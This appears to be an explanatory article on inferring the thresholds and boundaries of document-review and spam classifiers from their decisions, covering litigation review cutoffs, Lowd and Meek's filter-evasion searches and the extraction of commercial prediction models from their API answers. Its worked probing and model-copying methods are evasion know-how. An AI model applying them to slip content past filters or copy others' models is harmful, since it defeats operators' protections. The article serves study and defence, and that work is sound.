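# Inferring the Decision Thresholds of AI-Assisted Document Review Systems from Their Behaviour

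## How a review system turns a score into a decision, and what an observer can see

A document review system is software that scores documents and sorts them by a rule, with or without human review afterward. E-mail providers use such systems to keep out spam, law firms use them to find documents that a client must hand over in a lawsuit, and medical researchers use them to screen abstracts for systematic reviews. Usually, a classifier, a program that estimates which of two classes a document belongs to, gives each document a score. A higher score means that the document is more likely to belong to the class the operator is looking for. The system then acts on every document whose score reaches a set value, the threshold. The operator knows the threshold, but most other people who deal with the system don't, and can only watch what happens to documents. What they can learn about the threshold,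 and how many documents they need to learn it, depends on what they see and whether they are allowed to submit documents of their own.

### From text to decision

Suppose a company is in a dispute over a cancelled supply contract, and its files include an e-mail in which a purchasing manager asks a colleague how soon the company can drop the supplier. The company's lawyers must determine whether the e-mail is responsive, meaning that it falls within the other side's request for production. They use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which a model trained on human judgments ranks or selects documents. EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019), which more than fifty practitioners and experts helped to write, describe how such a review handles the e-mail.

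The software first extracts features from the e-mail's text, namely its words and phrases and how often and in what patterns they occur. It uses other documents, which human reviewers have coded as relevant or nonrelevant, to build a model of which features go with relevance. The model turns the e-mail's features into a score, s(x), where x is the document. The e-mail joins the predicted relevant set only if s(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold, which litigators call a cutoff. Lawyers may read the predicted relevant set before they produce it, but they typically do not read the rest, so a document wrongly included is much more likely to be corrected than one wrongly left out.

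Newer tools replace the training examples with written instructions to a language model. In aiR for Review, a product of the litigation-software company Relativity, the model scores each document as a whole number from 0 (highly not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant). Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics* states that a prediction is positive if the score is greater than or equal to the cutoff, which is the same form of rule as before. A document that the tool cannot process gets −1 and counts as neither positive nor negative. TAR teams likewise remove files with too little or too much text and use another workflow for any that need review. An outside observer who assumes that every missing document scored low will therefore be wrong about some of them.

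Many systems have more than one threshold. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse a design with two. The system rejects documents that score below the lower threshold, accepts those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a human reviewer, whose judgment, rather than the score, determines the outcome. Some reviews have no real threshold. In one-phase TAR, people keep reading and coding until they decide to stop, and *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (2021) describes the final sorting as the combined result of many user actions, which does not correspond to any single query or classifier.

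If a review system uses a threshold, its decision boundary is the set of possible documents whose score equals that threshold. An observer who gradually changes a document until the system treats it differently has crossed the boundary at one point, but may still not know where the rest of it lies.

### How operators choose the threshold

Operators choose the threshold t by balancing recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review finds, against precision, the share of found documents that are relevant. Lowering the threshold can only add documents to the selected set, so recall rises or stays the same. Precision usually falls, because documents with lower scores are less often relevant. The table illustrates the size of the effect on Relativity's scale, using an invented collection of 10,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant. The last column shows elusion, the share of rejected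 documents that are relevant.

| Cutoff | Documents selected | Relevant among them | Recall | Precision | Elusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 360 | 36% | 90% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 750 | 75% | 75% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 920 | 92% | 46% | 1.0% |

Moving the cutoff from 3 to 2 brings in another 1,000 documents, of which 170 are relevant, so a reviewer reads about six documents for each relevant one gained. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, give the general rule that if scores are accurate probabilities, a reviewer at score p must read 1/p documents to find one more relevant one. They add that this ratio has no particular connection with a recall goal. An operator who stops at p = 0.1, because the client will pay for at most ten documents read per relevant one found, may end up with 60 per cent recall or with 95.

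The choice of cutoff depends on which error the operator more wants to avoid. Relativity advises users to look for low elusion and high recall. Its tool for privileged documents, which a party may withhold, optimises for recall, and Relativity warns users to expect it to flag too many documents. Microsoft's *Decisions based on Relevance results in eDiscovery (Premium)* describes a default cutoff set where recall and precision balanced best, which users could move with a slider according to cost and risk. A single review can also have several cutoffs. In one matter that Relativity describes, the team grouped 46 requests for production into 10 prompts, which let it set a separate cutoff for each issue.

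A cutoff that works well for one collection may work poorly for another. In *SESR-Eval* (2025), a benchmark of 34,528 papers from 24 software engineering literature reviews, nine language models judged which papers belonged in each review. Changing the rating at which a paper counted as included notably affected the results, and the effect differed between reviews. None of the models combined high recall with reasonable precision.

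An outsider who knows the operator's aim and roughly how good the system is can make a reasonable guess at the threshold t before seeing any decisions. If scores are true probabilities, as Muric and Minton assume, an operator who wants as many correct decisions as possible sets t at 0.5, while one who wants the highest F1, which combines recall and precision, sets it at half the F1 achieved. For a system that reaches an F1 of 0.8, that threshold is 0.4, and it is never above 0.5 for any system.

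### What reaches an outsider

An observer with label-only access sees the decision on each document but not its score. This is the least information that still allows systematic inference document by document. Some systems show the score itself, and many show a category in between, though other parts of the display can reveal more than the category does. Rayyan, a tool for screening literature, displays five levels of likely inclusion but sorts by a finer internal score, so the order of the list reveals differences between documents at the same level. Even a tool that shows only "relevant" and "nonrelevant" uses an underlying measure to sort documents, as EDRM/Duke Law point out.

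Totals and delays also reveal information. An opponent who learns that 1,000 of 10,000 documents passed knows where the cutoff falls in the ranking, though not the cutoff score itself. If one document comes back after a day when others take a second, a person has probably reviewed it. The operator means to communicate the decision and perhaps the total, but probably not the delay. An unintended source of information about the decision process is called a side channel. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions electromagnetic emissions and the timing of a processor's cache as side channels that attackers have used to study models in edge computing, where the model runs close to its users.

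An observer's ability to choose the documents matters at least as much as what the system returns. A probe document is any document whose treatment someone observes in order to learn about the system. A spammer can write thousands of probes and mail them to their own account, but a party to a lawsuit can't add documents to the opponent's archive and has to rely on whatever the review releases. The query budget is the number of probes that an observer has the resources for, or that the system allows.

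An observer can use a system's answers for threshold inference or model extraction. Threshold inference means estimating where the decision changes. Model extraction is more ambitious because it means building a copy of the classifier or recovering its parameters. Zhao and colleagues call the copy a substitute model and its closeness to the original fidelity. Either task can succeed without the other. Someone may find that a filter's decision changes between two versions of a newsletter without knowing how it would treat an invoice. Someone with a copy that ranks every document in the right order still needs to see some decisions to estimate where the operator has set the threshold.

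### The number that decisions cannot reveal

Now suppose an observer has label-only access and an unlimited query budget. Even then the number t stays out of reach. Let g be any strictly increasing function, one that always turns a larger number into a larger number. Then

s(x) ≥ t exactly when g(s(x)) ≥ g(t).

A system that scores documents from 0 to 1 and has a threshold of 0.7 makes the same decision on every possible document as one that squares those scores and has a threshold of 0.49. So does a third system that multiplies the original scores by 100 and has a threshold of 70. No series of probe documents can therefore distinguish the three. This is the identification problem, in which infinitely many values of t fit the data equally well, however much data there is.

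Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) use the same fact to correct a classifier's probabilities in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*. They apply an increasing function to the probabilities, so comparing a probability with a threshold gives the same yes-or-no answer before and after the function is applied to both.

Decisions do identify which documents fall on each side of the threshold, and that is enough for many purposes. Recall, precision and elusion depend only on this split, so they are the same for all three systems.

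An observer can sometimes use outside knowledge to recover the number as well. If the observer knows that a tool scores from 0 to 4 in whole steps, only a few cutoffs are possible. It also helps to know that the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 95 per cent of the documents that score 0.95 belong to the class. An observer who trusts the calibration and can judge relevance unaided could estimate t from the documents that only just passed. If about 70 per cent of them are relevant, t is near 0.7. But when the scores are hidden, it is hard to know which documents only just passed.

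### Ten chosen documents against a hundred observed ones

An observer who knows each document's score can narrow down the threshold t by binary search. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, every decision follows the rule without error, and the observer can produce a document with any score. The observer starts with a document that scores 0.5. The threshold is at most 0.5 if the system accepts the document, and higher if the system rejects it. The next document's score is the midpoint of the remaining interval. If t = 0.7, the system rejects 0.5, accepts 0.75, and rejects 0.625 and 0.6875, so t must lie between 0.6875 and 0.75. Each document halves the interval, so n documents leave a width of 1/2ⁿ. After ten documents, the width is 1/1,024, just under 0.001. Plaud and colleagues note that the same search recovers a hidden score when the document is fixed and the evaluator can choose the threshold.

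Take away the choice of documents and the picture changes a good deal. The observer now watches 100 documents go by, with random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and learns only that t lies above the highest rejected score and no higher than the lowest accepted one. The 100 scores cut the line into 101 pieces with an average length of 1/101. But t tends to land in a longer piece than average, since long pieces cover more of the line. For n documents the expected length of the piece around t is

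[2 − tⁿ⁺¹ − (1 − t)ⁿ⁺¹] / (n + 1),

which is very close to 2/(n + 1) unless t sits near an end of the scale. For 100 documents that makes 2/101, or about 0.02. Getting down to 0.001 takes some 2,000 documents, where the active observer needed ten. Each further decimal place costs the active observer three or four more documents and makes the passive observer wait ten times as long.

Real scores are rarely spread so evenly. Muric and Minton found that scores in their record-matching system piled up near 0 and 1, and they simulate this with a mixture of two distributions, one peaking at each end. With a hundred scores from their balanced mixture, the expected gap around a threshold of 0.5 is roughly 0.3, about fifteen times the gap for evenly spread scores, because hardly any documents fall in the middle. But the exact position of t matters little where documents are so sparse, since moving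 it would change few decisions.

Halving has a different weakness in that one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half for good. According to Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results*, scores may shift slightly when the same document goes through twice, typically between adjacent levels such as 1 and 2. With a cutoff of 2, that shift reverses the decision. Such reversals are most likely close to the boundary, where most of the search's questions fall. If each answer had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, all ten would be right only about 35 per cent of the time. Asking three times at each step and going with the majority would raise that to about 75 per cent if the errors were independent, but it would take thirty documents.

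The larger obstacle is that observers rarely know s(x), so they cannot construct a document that scores 0.6875. They can only search between a document that the system accepts and one that it rejects to find a point on the decision boundary.

### Who would want to know

Hardly anyone wants to know the threshold t for its own sake. An evader needs only one version of a message that gets through. A competitor trying to avoid the expense of building the product wants the whole classifier, of which the threshold is a minor part.

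A party that suspects its opponent of setting the cutoff too high wants to know the recall, the share of relevant documents that the review found. Measuring recall takes a large sample, even with full access to the collection. Yang and colleagues estimate that a random sample must contain about 385 relevant documents to give a margin of error of five percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. If one document in a hundred is relevant, the sample must include about 38,500 documents.

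Auditors and researchers often want to know how far they can trust a system's scores, and yes-or-no answers can help them find out. Plaud and colleagues estimate how well calibrated a classifier's hidden probabilities are from one such answer per labelled example, without reconstructing any score, although the error bound they prove shrinks more slowly than the one for visible scores. Their method requires the evaluator to choose the threshold for each example, which outsiders cannot do in an ordinary review system with a fixed cutoff.

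Someone whose job application or online post the system has rejected wants to know how close it came to passing and what would have changed the outcome. Both questions concern the decision boundary near that document. People trying to evade the system want the same information, so an operator cannot easily give it to the rejected person without also helping them.

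## Learning a spam filter's boundary from accept-or-reject answers

A spammer who sends test messages to their own account learns only whether the filter accepted or blocked each one. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, were the first to ask how many such answers the spammer needs. Earlier research had worked out a spammer's best move assuming perfect knowledge of the filter, which spammers rarely have.

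In their version of the problem, the observer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can then submit any probe document and learn the decision on it. There is also a message that the spammer would most like to send, and every departure from it has a cost. Taking out the product's name, for instance, hurts a sales pitch more than taking out most other words. If xᵃ is the preferred message and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit, the cost of sending x instead is

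a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|.

The observer looks for the lowest-cost message that the filter accepts, or at least one whose cost is within a fixed factor of the lowest. There is no preset limit on the number of probes, but Lowd and Meek call a search efficient only if that number is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the space needed to write the filter down. The observer needs to learn only enough of the decision boundary to find such a message. The observer must also know which features the filter uses and be able to build a message with any combination of them, which Lowd and Meek call an idealization.

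### Measuring one weight against another

A linear filter multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It blocks a message if the total, w·x, exceeds the threshold T. Many spam filters worked this way in 2005. Lowd and Meek show how to recover the rule almost completely when the features can take any numerical value.

Suppose that a filter measures the percentage of capital letters in a message (x₁), the number of links per thousand words (x₂) and the length in hundreds of words (x₃), and that it blocks the message if

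2x₁ + 4x₂ − x₃ > 26.

The observer knows what the three features are but doesn't know any of the four numbers. The blocked message has the values (10, 8, 10) and the accepted one (4, 3, 12).

The observer begins with the blocked message and replaces its values, one at a time, with those of the accepted message. Changing the capitals gives (4, 8, 10), which the filter still blocks. Changing the links as well gives (4, 3, 10), which the filter accepts. These two probes differ only in their links, and the one with more links was blocked, so the weight on links is positive. Lowd and Meek call a pair of documents a sign witness if they differ in only one feature and the filter treats them differently. Finding the first sign witness takes at most one probe per feature, because the decision has to change somewhere between the two starting messages.

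The observer next runs a binary search on the number of links, keeping the other two values fixed. The filter accepts 5.5 and 6.75 and blocks 7.375, and further halving converges on 7. The observer still can't tell that the weight of links is 4, but rescaling the whole rule changes no decision, so the observer can set that weight to 1 and measure everything else in that unit.

The observer now sets the links to 6, which puts the message one unit below the threshold, and changes the other features one at a time until the decision flips. Capitals have to rise from 4 to just over 6, so two percentage points of capitals count as much as one link, and the weight of capitals is 0.5. Length has to fall from 10 to just under 6, so its weight is −0.25. In each line search, the observer doubles the size of the change until the filter blocks the message, then repeatedly halves the interval containing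 the crossing to locate it. If a very large change in either direction makes no difference, the observer treats the weight as zero.

The recovered rule is

0.5x₁ + x₂ − 0.25x₃ > 6.5,

which agrees with the original on every message. It took about forty probes to locate each crossing to within a hundredth. The original threshold of 26 remains unknown.

Once the observer knows the weights, the lowest-cost accepted message is easy to describe, because it differs from the preferred message only in the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost. Lowd and Meek prove that the observer can get as close to the minimum cost as desired with a polynomial number of probes. The work would be much easier if a linear filter returned the score w·x instead of a decision. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion* that one more probe than the number of features would then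 be enough to solve for the whole rule.

### Words can't be changed by half

Spam filters mostly classify a message by which words it contains. Each word is either present or absent, so the observer cannot adjust a feature gradually until the decision changes. To see whether a word has any effect, the observer needs a message close enough to the threshold that this word alone changes the decision, and such a message may not exist.

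Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether it exists is NP-complete. The proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to a given total. Anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds the answer quickly for every list, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Lowd and Meek turn the list into a filter by making each number the weight of a word and the total the threshold, then add one more word with a weight between 0 and 1. This last word can change a decision only if some combination of the others adds up to exactly the threshold.

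Suppose three words have weights of 3, 5 and 9, and the extra word has a weight of 0.5. If the threshold is 8, the extra word matters, because a message with the first two words scores exactly 8 and gets through, but adding the extra word gets it blocked. If the threshold is 10, the extra word never matters, since the nearest totals without it are 9 and 12. Three words have only eight combinations to check, but thirty have more than a billion. An observer who could read every weight would face the same difficulty, so it doesn't come from the filter's secrecy. This is the worst case, however, and many words in a given filter may be easy to test.

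A spammer has no use for a word that never changes a decision. Lowd and Meek therefore do not require the observer to learn every weight. They show that if all word changes count equally, the observer can still find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

Lowd and Meek's method starts from the accepted message and tests whether the filter still accepts it after one of its differences from the preferred message is removed, or after two are replaced with a single new one. When no such step works any more, no other accepted message can have fewer than half as many differences. If one did, its differences would have to lower the score as far as the longer list does, so the strongest of them would outweigh the two weakest in the longer list combined. Replacing those two with that one would then have worked. The observer learns how certain words compare with one another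 without having to measure the effect of any of them. The guarantee holds only when all differences are equally harmful to the message, and Lowd and Meek have no comparable result for words whose removal harms it to different degrees.

All of this depends on the filter being linear. Lowd and Meek give a simple example of why efficient search can fail when filters follow arbitrary logical rules about words. If a filter accepts only two messages and the observer has the one they want less, they can find the other only by luck or by searching exponentially many combinations. By contrast, a filter is easy to learn if it blocks a message only when the message meets every condition on a fixed list, such as containing one word and lacking another. The observer can take a blocked message, reverse its features one at a time, and work out the whole list from the answers.

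### The Hotmail experiment

To test the method on real text, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features, that volunteer recipients had labelled by hand as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes model, which estimates each word's association with spam separately, and the other was a maximum entropy model, which fits all the weights together. They set each filter's threshold so that it misclassified 10 per cent of the legitimate test messages as spam. This rate is high, although they think inconsistent labelling by the volunteers inflated it. A provider that wanted to lose less legitimate mail would raise the threshold, which could only bring the nearest accepted message closer to the spammer's preferred one.

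The simulated observer did not know all 290,000 features. Lowd and Meek gave it a list of English words: 23,000 from a dictionary, the 1,000 most common in the training data, or 1,000 chosen at random. They ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list, starting each run from one spam message and one legitimate message. They also shortened the search by having it remember failed changes and test far fewer pairs of words. The table gives their results for the runs that were able to start. The cost ratio compares the number of changed words with the smallest number that would have worked.

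| Words available | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost ratio | Median probes | Most probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most frequent | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most frequent | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
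| 1,000 random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In every setting, at least half the messages the algorithm found were within 17 per cent of the minimum cost. The worst was 50 per cent above the minimum, well under the 100 per cent the proof allows. A short word list did almost as well as the dictionary with around a tenth of the probes. The naive Bayes filter took more probes than the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek attribute this to the maximum entropy filter having more words with large weights, so fewer changes were needed to cross the threshold and fewer had to be tested.

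The search could not begin in 16.3 per cent of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6 per cent of the maximum entropy runs, because the observer found no feature that changed the decision. Lowd and Meek had allowed it to change only the message body, and in these runs the remaining features carried so much weight that no change to the body altered the decision. They expect that a real spammer would get round this by also changing the subject line or by starting from another pair of messages. The table leaves these runs out, so its medians understate the difficulty that an observer with an arbitrary pair of messages should expect.

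### What 9,000 probes would mean for a mailbox

At one probe a second, the smallest median in the table (9,000 probes) takes two and a half hours and the largest (261,000) takes about three days. But a mailbox that received a message every second would look odd to any provider. If an observer sends only 100 probes a day to a single account, the smallest median takes three months and the largest just over seven years. Using a hundred accounts would cut the seven years to less than four weeks, provided the same filter with the same threshold protects all of them.

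In a poster about the work, Lowd and Meek called the number of queries reasonable and recommended sending them in parallel. They had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they say that someone who knows the domain could manage with far fewer queries. Nelson and colleagues stress that more queries take more resources and arouse more suspicion, and that the usual ways around this, such as opening several accounts or sending more slowly, demand more sophistication from the attacker. The simulation could not show whether providers notice repeated probing, because it did not include anyone monitoring the mailbox.

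The theory also treats a probe as a list of features, but an observer can only send a real filter e-mails. Many different e-mails can contain the same set of words, and some combinations of features match no possible e-mail. To test a particular combination, the observer has to write an e-mail with exactly those features, which *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) describes as generally difficult. The experiment made this easy by using only the presence of English words as features.

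An observer who knew every document's score needed only ten documents to locate a threshold to within a thousandth. With the spam filter, the scores are unknown, so the observer must first learn how heavily the filter weights a thousand words relative to one another.

### Boundaries that bend

The same paper by Nelson and colleagues extends the problem from linear filters to a much larger family, the convex-inducing classifiers, in which either the blocked messages or the accepted ones form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. The family includes systems that accept any message within a certain distance of normal mail, and systems that block a message only if it fails several linear tests at once. It also includes Lowd and Meek's linear filters, for which both sets are convex.

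When the blocked set is convex, the observer can rule out a whole region of messages by probing only its corners. With numerical features and the cost formula above, the messages whose changes cost at most C in total form a many-dimensional diamond around the preferred message. With D features, the diamond has 2 × D corners, each of which changes only one feature. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity guarantees that it blocks everything inside, so the cheapest accepted message must cost more than C. If it accepts a corner, the cheapest costs C or less. A binary search on C then narrows the range that contains the minimum cost. With 1,000 features, a starting range whose upper limit is 100 times the lower, and a target within 10 per cent of the minimum, the search needs at most six rounds, or 12,000 probes. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version and prove that, in the worst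 case, any method needs at least as many probes as there are features.

At the end of this search the observer has one good message but still knows very little about the rest of the boundary. Nelson and colleagues regard this as their most important result. The number of probes needed to copy the boundary of an arbitrary convex set grows exponentially with the number of features, so for this family, inferring the threshold around one document can take few probes while extracting the model is infeasible.

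The result depends on its assumptions, though. If the accepted set is convex instead, the best method Nelson and colleagues have needs on the order of D⁵ probes for D features, or 10¹⁵ for 1,000 features. The result also depends on how the observer measures changes to a message. Nelson and colleagues prove that no method is efficient for a convex blocked set if the measure is straight-line distance, which is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. For 100 features and a tolerance of 10 per cent, their formula gives a minimum of more than 10³⁷ probes in the worst case. Adding up the changes is a more natural measure for edits to an e-mail, so this pessimistic result probably matters less for spam. But the theory also assumes numerical features, and in *Classifier Evasion* the same group notes that Lowd and Meek's factor of two for linear filters was still the only known result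 outside the convex family.

Filters built on neural networks generally fall outside it as well. Cryptographers have studied whether such a network can be copied from its decisions alone. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports the first practical experiments to do this, on networks trained to recognise small images, though the method was not feasible for networks with many neurons. Carlini and colleagues then claimed a method that scales polynomially with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a gap in that claim. The method recovers a neuron's weights from inputs at which the neuron switches on or off, but in trained networks some neurons are on for practically every input. The number of queries needed to find an input at which such a neuron switches rises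 exponentially with the depth of the network, and without that neuron's weights, the method copies the later layers incorrectly.

Ito and colleagues' workaround reproduces the network's decisions as long as those neurons stay on. All of these methods depend on changing numerical inputs by tiny amounts, which an observer again couldn't do with a filter that reads words.

### Three questions left open in 2005

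Among the questions Lowd and Meek left open was what an observer could learn by watching alone, when sending test messages would be too expensive. On a single line of scores, a passive observer needs vastly more documents than an active one. With more than one feature, an active observer can lose this advantage if they must choose messages from a fixed pool. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares such an observer with one who can write any probe. For a linear filter with two features, the observer who writes probes needs a number of answers proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the share of messages that the observer's copy of the filter gets wrong. The observer limited to the pool needs a number proportional to 1/ε, which is no better than watching passively.

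They explain this by treating the messages in the pool as points around a circle. A straight boundary can separate any one point from all the others, so an observer who learns that the filter accepts 99 of 100 messages still can't infer its answer on the last, and may have to ask about every message. An observer who can write new messages can also test points off the circle, where the boundary continues, and use the answers to narrow down its position.

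Watching is even slower when one class is rare. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) studies linear classifiers that put only a small share p of documents on one side. At p = 0.01, an observer has to see about 100 decisions before meeting the first document from the rare side. With many features, that document barely helps the observer find the next, and an observer restricted to a pool of reasonable size needs roughly d/p answers, where d is the number of features. For 1,000 features, that is about 100,000 answers. An observer who can write probes needs about 1/p answers for the first search, then a number roughly proportional to d. The two messages that Lowd and Meek give their observer at the start are valuable because they remove the need for this first search. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume features that follow a bell curve, which word counts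 do not, so the figures show how the two approaches compare and shouldn't be read as forecasts for a mailbox.

Their method still works when some answers are wrong, so it also bears on Lowd and Meek's question about noisy classifiers. The copy's error is at most a constant multiple of the best linear rule's error, plus ε. Noise that the operator adds on purpose is harder to assess. Nelson and colleagues think a filter that decides partly at random should be harder to evade, because each answer reveals little about the underlying probabilities, but as of 2010 nobody had proved that evading it takes more queries. Random decisions also misfile some mail. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) summarises an analysis in which the operator's best policy tended to be either to randomise uniformly, without regard to accuracy, or not to randomise at all.

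The last question was whether knowledge of today's filter would help against tomorrow's. Every method described so far assumes that the weights and the threshold stay fixed during probing. An observer who spends three months on 9,000 probes may end up combining measurements from several different filters, and a sign witness found in the first week may no longer be one in the last. Retraining can protect the filter in this way, but Nelson and colleagues warn that if the filter learns from the mail it receives, the probes become part of its training data and can make it worse. An operator who labels every probe as spam may stop the evasion, but many of the probes look like ordinary mail, so the retrained filter would block ordinary mail too.

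## Copying models through commercial prediction services

The spammer in Lowd and Meek's experiment saw only decisions, so needed thousands of probes. Commercial prediction services often give their customers much more information. By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, all let customers upload data, train a classifier on it and get predictions over the internet. With each predicted class, or label, these services returned a confidence value, typically the probability the classifier gave to that class.

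Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that the answers from commercial prediction services were enough to copy several common kinds of classifier, often perfectly and for a few cents. Google and BigML let the owner of a classifier charge other customers for its predictions, but it is hard to keep charging a customer who has a copy. A copy also helps someone who wants to avoid a spam or fraud detector, because they can test any number of documents on it without the operator knowing. When testing the live services, the researchers attacked only classifiers they had trained in their own accounts, and they reported the results to the companies in February 2016.

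### Three answers for three unknowns

All the services supported logistic regression, which adds a constant β to the weighted total that a linear filter uses and converts the result into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β))).

Anyone who knows p can undo the conversion by taking the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p divided by 1 − p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

The observer chose x and can calculate the left-hand side from the answer, so each answer gives a linear equation in the weights and the constant. With d weights and one constant to find, d + 1 answers are enough if the equations are linearly independent. The same number is enough for a linear filter that returns its score.

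Suppose a classifier identifies documents about a cancelled supply contract using only the number of times "supplier" (x₁) and "terminate" (x₂) appear in each document. The observer submits three documents.

| Document | "supplier" | "terminate" | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.154465 | −1.7 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.289050 | −0.9 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 0.731059 | 1.0 |

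Document B has two more mentions of "supplier" than A and its log-odds are 0.8 higher, so the weight of "supplier" is 0.4. Document C has three more mentions of "terminate" than A and its log-odds are 2.7 higher, so that weight is 0.9. Putting both weights into the equation for A gives β = −1.7 − 0.4 − 0.9 = −3. The observer can now calculate the probability for any document without querying the service.

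Tramèr and colleagues did this for six two-class data sets with between 2 and 112 features. The copies made the same decision as the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The observer can choose the inputs at random and send them all at once, because no query depends on an earlier answer. The number of queries also doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so a customer could have a service train a classifier on an enormous data set and then copy it with d + 1 predictions.

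None of these experiments used text, although Tramèr and colleagues expected word counts to be easy to handle. If a classifier uses only whether each of 1,000 words is present, an empty document reveals the constant and a document containing a single word reveals that word's weight, so 1,001 documents are enough to copy it. Lowd and Meek's larger filter, a maximum entropy model equivalent to logistic regression, had almost 290,000 features. If it had returned exact probabilities at the $0.0001 that Amazon charged per prediction, a complete copy would have cost about $29.

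### The price of a copy on Amazon and BigML

Amazon's service was harder to copy than the worked example because it transformed the inputs first. By default, it divided each numerical feature, such as a person's age, into ranges and gave each range its own weight. The observer didn't know the boundaries of these ranges. Tramèr and colleagues found them by varying one number at a time until the returned probability jumped, and then solved the equations as before. Amazon also accepted inputs with missing features, which it treated as zeros, so the observer could fill in one feature and get an equation with one unknown weight.

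Amazon's documentation left some of these details out. The researchers guessed at them, built a copy based on each guess and compared its predictions with the service's. The table shows the results on the live services. Every copy in it agreed with the original on all the inputs tested.

| Service | Data set | Type of classifier | Queries | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Circles (artificial data) | Logistic regression | 278 | 28 | $0.03 |
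| Amazon | Iris (flower species) | Logistic regression | 644 | 68 | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Digits (handwritten numerals) | Logistic regression | 650 | 70 | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Adult (income) | Logistic regression | 1,485 | 149 | $0.15 |
| BigML | German Credit (loan risk) | Decision tree | 1,150 | 631 | Set by owner |
| BigML | Steak Survey (how people like their steak) | Decision tree | 4,013 | 2,088 | Set by owner |

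Waiting for the services to reply took most of the time. The Digits model needed more queries than expected from its 64 features because it has ten classes, each with its own set of weights.

Tramèr and colleagues compared the copy and the original on records that resembled the training data, and on inputs drawn at random from everything the classifier could accept. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 1,112 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2 per cent of the realistic records and 94.3 per cent of the random inputs. With 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9 per cent. The equations for a neural network aren't linear, so the observer has to approximate a solution step by step and may find one that fits the answers without matching the original everywhere.

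### Identifying the leaves of a tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a number is above 40, and ends at a leaf with a label and a confidence value. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same answer, so there is no smooth formula to solve. But the confidence value usually has enough digits to distinguish the leaves.

In the paper's example, the observer submits a red item of size 50. The observer then keeps the colour fixed, searches through the possible sizes, and finds that the confidence value changes at 40 and at 60. The first leaf therefore holds red items with sizes between 40 and 60, and sizes outside that range lead to other leaves. The observer varies the colour in the same way, then moves to a new leaf and repeats the search until every branch leads to a leaf already explored.

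BigML also answered queries with missing features. If a test needed a missing feature, the tree stopped there and returned the label and confidence value stored at that point. An observer could submit a blank input to get the answer at the root, then fill in one feature at a time. The answer would change only when they filled in the feature tested at the root. Tramèr and colleagues repeated this process down the tree to copy eight public BigML trees, using between 1,150 and 29,609 queries for each. Every copy agreed with its original on at least 99.6 per cent of inputs by both measures.

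Two of the trees dealt with e-mail. One predicted whether Gmail would mark a message as important and took 4,081 queries. The other was a spam filter with 219 leaves and took 21,808. The spam filter was harder because its leaves had only 78 different combinations of label and confidence value. When two neighbouring leaves have the same combination, the observer can cross between them without noticing.

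### Without the probabilities

The obvious response is to return only labels. The observer then has only labels to work with, as in Lowd and Meek's work, and Tramèr and colleagues first tried Lowd and Meek's line search. They also tried what they call adaptive retraining. The observer submits some random inputs and trains a rough copy on the labels. The observer then queries inputs near the copy's decision boundary, where the copy's predictions are least certain, retrains the copy with the new labels added, and repeats the process. If the copy improves, its boundary moves closer to the original's, so the queries do too.

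| Type of classifier | Average queries with probabilities | Average queries with labels only | Agreement using labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 | Over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.2% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | None available | 2,050 | Over 99% |

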